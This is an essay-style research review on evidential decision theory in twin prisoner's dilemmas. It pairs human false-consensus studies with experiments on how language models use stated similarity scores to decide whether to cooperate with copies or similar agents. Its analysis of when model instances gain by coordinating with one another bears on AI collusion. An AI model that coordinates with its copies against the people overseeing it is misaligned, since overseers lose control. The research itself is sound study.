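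One revised form of EDT in effect treats every deviation as a slip. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes it as making only decisions the agent would still endorse once it knew it had made them. An instance that knows it has decided to cooperate, and holds its credence about the twin fixed, gains a point by switching. It has no reason to switch if it has decided to defect, so only defecting passes the test. But an instance that reasons its way to a switch hasn't made a random slip, and its twin may well reason the same way.

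The stakes determine how certain an instance can be of its model's disposition and still have reason to cooperate. In the running case, if the model slips 5% of the time, the instance would need more than about 6% credence that the model is a defector to have that reason. With the million-dollar payoffs and a 1% slip rate, a credence of about one in 100,000 would be enough.

Even so, a public record of instances cooperating on evidential grounds would weaken those grounds for any instance that read it and expected the same action rate on its own prompt. At high stakes, the record would need about a thousand runs to make defecting the better choice. In the running case, one recorded run would be enough for an instance with any beta prior, because Δ would then be 1/(a + b + 2), which is always below 1/2.

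## Do people and language models weigh their own choice correctly?

Psychologists have studied a human version of this problem. A person who has just made a choice has one observation of how people like them choose, much as an instance that has just cooperated has one sample of its model's behaviour. Early researchers thought people were wrong to generalize from that observation. Later researchers asked how much weight the observation deserves and whether people give it that much.

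### The sandwich board

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. For half the students the sign read "Repent", and for the other half "Eat at Joe's". Anyone who refused still got course credit. The students decided in private and then estimated how many others would agree:

| Sign | Students who agreed | Average estimate by those who agreed | Average estimate by those who refused |
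|---|---|---|---|
| Repent | 20 of 40 | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Eat at Joe's | 28 of 40 | 60.8% | 43.3% |

Students who agreed to the request and students who refused it both thought that most others would do the same as they had. Since both groups were estimating the same percentage, at least one group had to be wrong. Ross and colleagues called this a false consensus. They found about the same gap between the two groups' estimates among 104 students who only imagined the request. They also found a gap in the same direction on 32 of 34 questionnaire items, including a preference for brown bread and the expectation that someone would discover extraterrestrial life by 2000.

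### A legitimate sample of one

Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, argues that such a gap need not be a mistake. Suppose two people each draw one chip from a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions, and one draws blue and the other red. They should give different estimates of the share of blue chips, even though they can't both be right. If one chip had no effect on an estimate, the next would have none either, and a person could draw 100,000 chips without learning anything. Dawes likens a student's own decision to one of these chips, and asks why it should be less diagnostic of what Stanford students do than the previous participant's decision.

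With a uniform prior, a student who agrees should raise their estimate of the share who would agree from 1/2 to 2/3, and a student who refuses should lower it to 1/3, a gap of 33 points. The gap at Stanford averaged 29 points over the two signs. The "Repent" estimates match a beta prior with mean 0.39 and strength 1.5, and the "Eat at Joe's" estimates match one with mean 0.52 and strength 4.7. Both priors are reasonable for someone who has never seen anyone face such a request, so the gaps alone don't prove that the students reasoned badly.

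Some of Dawes's colleagues accepted his argument only for small groups, where a person's own answer visibly affects the group's rate. His example shows why group size doesn't matter. Three people answer two yes-or-no questions. One person says yes to the first question only, and the other two say yes to the second only. Someone who estimates a yes rate of 1/2 for both questions has a mean squared error of 1/36. If each person instead estimates 5/9 for the question they said yes to and 4/9 for the other, the error falls to 2/81.

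The difference between these estimates, 1/9, is Δ. The two rates are 1/3 and 2/3, so m is 1/2, v is 1/36, and v/(m(1 − m)) is 1/9. The error also falls by a ninth, the share of the spread that one observation should remove on average. These results don't depend on the number of people. With three million people and the same two rates, the best estimates would still be 5/9 and 4/9, even though no one person could noticeably affect the rates.

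There is some evidence that the strategy works outside such examples. Dawes reports that he and Mulford asked Oregon students to guess how most Berkeley students had answered items from a personality test. The guesses were quite accurate when the Oregon students thought the majority agreed with them, and not at all accurate when they thought it didn't.

If one's own choice is a sample like any other, it should count as much as a stranger's. In *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) therefore call a consensus effect truly false only if people give their own decision more weight than that of a randomly selected person from the same population.

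### One's own answer against a stranger's

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, ran this kind of test on 97 students at Brown University. The students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". They also saw an answer that supposedly came from another student, picked at random from a database. Their final estimates of how many people would agree with the statement were:

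| | Other student agreed | Other student disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **Student agreed** | 71.1% | 58.9% |
| **Student disagreed** | 47.2% | 40.4% |

A student's own answer made a difference of 21.2 points to their estimate on average, and the stranger's answer made a difference of 9.5. In the two cases where the answers differed, students had the same evidence, one agreement and one disagreement. Their estimates should have been equal, but they were almost 12 points apart.

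The students' only error under every prior was giving their own answer more weight than the stranger's. Whether they gave their own answer too much weight depends on the prior. Under a uniform prior, each answer should make a difference of 25 points, so they gave their own slightly too little weight and the stranger's far too little. Under a beta prior with a strength of 4.5, each answer should make a difference of about 15 points, so they gave their own too much.

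People also neglect single observations that aren't about themselves. Krueger and Clement asked another group of students about an urn in which every mixture of red and blue chips was equally likely. When told to imagine drawing one blue chip, three quarters of the students kept their estimate of the share of blue chips at 50%, when it should have risen to 67%. Krueger and Clement suggest that when people make predictions about other people, updating too little and favouring themselves may partly cancel out. Someone who knows only their own choice could then give a sensible estimate because two errors offset each other.

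#### Twenty strangers who all agreed

More evidence about other people makes it easier to tell whether someone has good reason to rely on their own choice. Another 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined learning the choices of one participant, then 3, then 20, all of whom had agreed. At first, students who would have agreed themselves gave estimates 19.8 points higher than those who would have refused. The gap was still 14.9 points after they imagined 20 participants agreeing.

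Krueger and Clement put the correct gap under a uniform prior at 4.55 points. If the student's own choice is the 21st observation, the formula gives 1/23, or 4.3 points. Another beta prior wouldn't justify a much larger gap, because Δ can't exceed 1/21, or 4.8 points, after 20 observations. The final estimates were also far too low. The two groups gave 67% and 52%, but a uniform prior supports more than 90% for both.

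A student who found 20 agreements out of 20 hard to believe would have had reason to stay cautious and keep relying on their own choice, which may explain part of the result. But students also updated too little about the urn, reaching only 84% after 20 blue chips, when the correct answer was 95%.

#### Knowing how typical one is

In another experiment, 122 students estimated what percentage of American adults would agree with each of 40 personality statements. Krueger and Clement warned some of them about the bias, showed others the true percentage after each estimate, and did both for a third group. Students who agreed with a statement gave estimates about 11 points higher on average than students who disagreed, and neither the warning nor the feedback reliably narrowed this gap.

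About half of this gap was justified. The true percentages had a standard deviation of 16 points, and their correlation with a student's own answers was 0.18 on average, so the best linear estimate from a student's own answer alone would have had a gap of about 6 points. The students' estimates would have been less accurate if they had ignored their own answers, because those answers contributed almost all of the accuracy.

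Some students' answers were much more typical of the population than others', and the more typical students should have generalized more from their own answers. They didn't, because students apparently had no idea how typical they were. The correlation between how typical a student was and how much they generalized was 0.003.

### When other people's choices are on the screen

*The False Consensus Effect Disappears* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2001) reports the opposite result from an earlier experiment, in which people were paid for accurate estimates. Groups of 16 made two-way choices, such as taking their payment immediately or waiting a month for 10% more. For half of these choices, each person saw what four others had chosen, then estimated the choices of the remaining eleven. People used their own choice as evidence, but they gave it less weight than a stranger's.

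The 2004 experiment tested whether this depends on how easily people can get the information. Each of 128 students started with 10 euros and belonged to a group of four. Any member could call for a lottery, which took 2 euros from everyone in the group and gave 10 euros to one of them at random. The students then estimated how many of the twelve people in the other three groups had called for a lottery, and an exact answer earned 15 euros.

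In one condition, the screen showed how many lotteries the student's group had held. In the other, it showed only the student's own payoff, from which the student could work out the number. For example, a student who called for a lottery and finished with 16 euros must have won one of two lotteries, so exactly one other member had also called for a lottery.

Either way, all four members knew the same four decisions, so those who had called for a lottery should have given the same estimates as those who hadn't. When the screen showed the number, the callers gave lower estimates in seven of the nine groups with mixed choices and higher estimates in one. When students had to work the number out, the callers gave higher estimates in all ten mixed groups, by more than three people out of twelve in six of them.

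The arithmetic was easy, but most students seem not to have thought of doing it. They spent 59 seconds on the estimate on average, compared with 77 seconds for students who could read the number off the screen. Of the eleven who mentioned using the number of lotteries, ten had worked it out correctly. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the false consensus effect comes from a failure to process information, not from egocentricity.

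Displaying the information didn't make the estimates more accurate, though. The average error was 3.1 people when the screen showed the number and 2.7 when it didn't. Engelmann and Strobel suspect that students who could see the number relied on it too heavily. People therefore seem to give their own choice a lot of weight when they have no other information, and too little when the screen shows strangers' choices. An instance that has seen no other runs has no other information either, and in that situation relying heavily on one's own choice may be correct.

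### Do expectations shape choices instead?

People who choose differently might also give different estimates because they had different expectations before choosing. Suppose some students agree to wear the "Repent" sign only because they expect most others to wear it too, and they don't want to look foolish alone. The students who agree will then give higher estimates than those who refuse, even if none of them treats their own decision as evidence. A gap that arises this way couldn't be used to estimate Δ.

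For such a student, the expectation also screens off the choice. A student who already knows that they expect 60% agreement learns nothing more about other people by acting on that expectation. This is the same argument as the tickle defence, with an expectation in place of a desire.

Krueger and Clement's experiment with 20 strangers allows a rough test of whether expectations shape choices. About half the students stated their own choice before making any estimates, and the rest did so after reading that 20 out of 20 people had agreed to wear the sign. If expectations matter, the second group should have been more willing to wear it. In that group, 43% said they would, compared with 31% in the first. The difference is in the predicted direction but narrowly missed statistical significance.

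Engelmann and Strobel chose their lottery partly to avoid this problem. In a game about contributing to a common pool, someone might contribute because they expect others to and think it fair to do the same, but neither calling for a lottery nor declining is obviously the fair choice. The students' guesses still showed a consensus effect. Of the 23 students who called for a lottery and were asked for an estimate before any feedback, 21 guessed that at least two of the other three members of their group had done the same. Six of the nine who hadn't called for one guessed that at most one other member had. A few students wrote that they had declined because they expected others to call for lotteries, and this reasoning would have reduced the effect.

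So expectations can't explain every consensus effect, but they may have widened the 40-point gap for the "Repent" sign. They are harder to rule out in a prisoner's dilemma, where a person may cooperate because they expect the other player to.

### Telling a model how similar the other player is

In most experiments on language models, the model doesn't have to estimate how similar the other agent is. The prompt states the similarity, and the researchers observe how the model uses it. Kundu and colleagues told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, varying X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They used the game from the running example, instructed the models to maximize their own points, and took ten samples per setting.

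| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none to full, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |

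The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Ten samples are too few to locate a switch precisely, and standard errors in some of the follow-up tests were around 16 points.

Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning suggests an explanation for its surprising decline at high scores. On some runs at 80%, it calculated that cooperating was worth more. On a run at 100%, it argued that defecting is better whatever the other player does, that an identical reasoner would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. It used similarity to predict the other player's action, but not to compare its own two options. This argument may seem more convincing the closer the score is to 100%. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned the same way.

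Kundu and colleagues had another language model label the reasons the models gave in their reasoning. Maximizing one's own payoff was important for every model. The argument that similar players will probably reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. The models rarely expressed concern for the players' combined payoff. Insofar as written reasoning reflects what drives a choice, these models cooperated because they thought it would increase their own payoff.

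#### An equilibrium for similar players

To describe this behaviour, Kundu and colleagues define a similarity value b. When a player considers switching to another strategy, b is the probability that the other player makes the same switch. Otherwise the other player stays put. If both normally cooperate with probability x and one considers cooperating with probability y instead, that player should expect the other to cooperate with probability

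$$(1-b)\,x+b\,y$$

This is the formula for a twin's action given one's own, with b in place of Δ and x in place of the prior mean.

A strategy is an equilibrium if, on this assumption, no player would gain by switching. With b = 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds as well as possible to what the others are doing. With b = 1, the players get the best result they can by all acting alike. In the running case, always defecting is the only equilibrium when b is below 1/2, and always cooperating is the only one when b is above 1/2. EDT gives the same threshold for Δ.

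The definition also specifies what a defection would imply about the other player, which certainty about cooperation does not determine. If everyone cooperates in equilibrium, a player who considers defecting assumes that the other would also defect with probability b.

Not every game has such an equilibrium. In Kundu and colleagues' version of the traveler's dilemma, two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5 dollars, and the cheaper one takes customers from the other. This game has none when b is between 2/5 and 1/2. Kundu and colleagues use the concept to describe how models behave and take no position on whether a rational agent would follow it. A defender of CDT would reject it for any b above zero.

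### Scores with nothing behind them

A score should influence a model's choice only if it carries information about the other player's choice. Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The ten possible sources included expert exam questions, personality tests, and the same prisoner's dilemma. Two others were controls in which an outside process assigned each agent a random series of die rolls or coin tosses. The prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant the source was.

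Gemini and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to the other scores, and GPT-5.4 mini ignored every score. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized that the dice and coins were irrelevant, but when the random score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. In the original experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt stated that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. People can behave similarly. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Burger and colleagues in which people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday.

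The wording affected the models' choices when it shouldn't have. Being 20% different ought to mean the same as being 80% similar, but when Kundu and colleagues described players by their differences, Claude defected at every score and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%.

Adding a third player also reduced cooperation. In a game about contributing to a common pool, DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity to each of two players, the chance that both contribute is only 25%. But each contribution adds the same amount to everyone's payoff, so a player maximizing expected payoff needs to consider only the expected number of contributors, and the threshold is still 50%.

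When the same five models played the same game with similarity scores computed from real answers, how often they cooperated depended heavily on how the scores were computed. For Humanity's Last Exam, scores based on how often two models gave the same answer led to an average payoff of 1.016 points, meaning the models cooperated less than 2% of the time. When the models judged their own similarity from each other's answers and explanations, the average payoff was 1.623, meaning they cooperated about 62% of the time. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes similarity-induced cooperation of this kind as potentially "poorly grounded".

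### Inferring similarity and reasoning about it

Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. They found that when the other player's policy was correlated with a model's own, the model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of itself, so being a copy did not in itself increase cooperation.

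Under EDT, it is right to disregard identity itself. But a correlation between policies is not the same as Δ, which can be zero even for twins. Kundu and colleagues write that the prompt told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. This in effect gives agents a Δ of 1, so the setting can't show whether models would work out Δ correctly for themselves.

Other agents have had to infer from evidence how similar they are to their partners. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory of embedded Bayesian agents to language models. The agents saw a history of their play with each other, or of how each had played against the same third parties. In simple social dilemmas, agents that planned optimally settled consistently into stable cooperation. Following the theory, Meulemans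 and colleagues explain that the agents cooperated because they used their own decisions as evidence about similar partners.

A history can be much more informative than a single score, because it can show separately what the partner did when the agent cooperated and when it defected. But this requires the agent to have done both. If both agents defected in all 50 rounds, they agreed every time, but the history doesn't show what the partner does when the agent cooperates.

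Models' opinions about decision theory may be changing too. Kundu and colleagues cite Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), who built a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. A model that favours EDT will give more weight to its beliefs about its twin, so an incorrect value of Δ can harm its decisions more.

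### Why an agreement rate is the wrong input

For most of their benchmarks, Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity as the percentage of questions on which two models gave identical answers. For a single choice between two actions, the corresponding number is the agreement rate. Twins agree if both cooperate, which has probability m² + v, or if both defect, which has probability (1 − m)² + v. Adding these and replacing v with m(1 − m)Δ gives

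$$\text{agreement rate}=1-2m(1-m)(1-\Delta)$$

The agreement rate can be high because Δ is high or because one action is much more common than the other. The engineer's 98% agreement with a Δ of zero was entirely of the second kind. Kundu and colleagues mention agents that might know only that they gave the same responses 95% of the time. For twins in the running case, that leaves a great deal open:

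| Agreement rate | Prior mean for cooperation | Twin cooperates, if this instance does | Δ | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 95% | 0.90 | Cooperating |
| 95% | 10% | 75% | 0.72 | Cooperating |
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.47 | Defecting |
| 95% | 3% | 17% | 0.14 | Defecting |

If two models each cooperate on only 2% of runs, their actions would match 96% of the time even if they were independent, so a 95% agreement rate wouldn't be evidence of a positive correlation.

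People make this mistake as well. Dawes describes a problem in which 80% of people dream in colour and partners' dreams are unrelated. Both partners then dream in colour in 64% of couples and neither does in 4%, so 68% of couples match. When people are told that 68% of couples match and that one partner dreams in colour, they put the chance that the other does too at 68%, when it is 80%. Dawes attributes this to how easily people make up a story in which like seeks like. The error is larger when one partner doesn't dream in colour, because the same reasoning gives a 68% chance that the other doesn't either, and the correct figure is 20%.

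Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. For twins choosing between two actions, chance agreement is m² + (1 − m)², and kappa equals Δ.

Kundu and colleagues used a weighted kappa for two benchmarks with graded answers and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Kappa runs from −1 to 1, so a linear rescaling would turn chance agreement, a kappa of 0, into a score of 50%. A model that used this score as Δ would be at the threshold for cooperating with an agent whose answers were unrelated to its own. Even an unscaled kappa would measure agreement across all of a benchmark's questions, and Δ could be quite different for a particular prisoner's dilemma prompt.

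### Which quantity were the models using?

Kundu and colleagues told the models that the percentage measured how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions on the same problem. They didn't say how to convert it into a probability for the other player's action, so the models' behaviour is the best guide to how they converted it. The models might have treated a score of s as Δ itself. They might instead have treated it as the chance that the other player matches their action, whichever they choose, which would make Δ equal to 2s − 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes reasoned the second way. At a score of 80%, it calculated an expected 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which assumes that the other player would cooperate 20% of the time if Haiku defected.

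These readings predict different switching points, especially when cooperation is more valuable. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit that each cooperator gives the other player and kept the cost of cooperating at one point:

| Points each for mutual cooperation | Switch if the score is Δ | Switch if the score is the chance of matching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |

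With two points for mutual cooperation, switches between 60% and 80% don't clearly favour either reading. With the larger benefits, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once scores reached 10% to 30%, far below what the second reading allows. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 had no qualitative effect, as both readings predict. When Kundu and colleagues gave Gemini its highest reasoning setting in the original game, its switch became very sharp, in line with the threshold of 50%.

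So these three models, at least, used the score s much as one should use Δ. Many runs did so by assuming that the other player would copy the action with probability s and otherwise defect. In these games, that assumption gives the same switching points as treating s as Δ, because the prior mean doesn't affect them.

The models mostly failed to check whether the score was suited to this role. A score from random coin tosses corresponds to a Δ of zero whatever its value, but Gemini and Claude still acted on the displayed score. In the lottery experiment, by contrast, people could overlook useful information that wasn't displayed.

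A more direct test would give models an agreement rate and the facts that explain it. For example, a prompt could state that pairs of instances agreed in 98% of 10,000 earlier trials, and that each instance independently defected 99% of the time. A model that treated the 98% as Δ would cooperate and expect about 1.96 points. If its twin behaved as in those trials, it would average 0.02 points by cooperating, compared with 1.02 by defecting.
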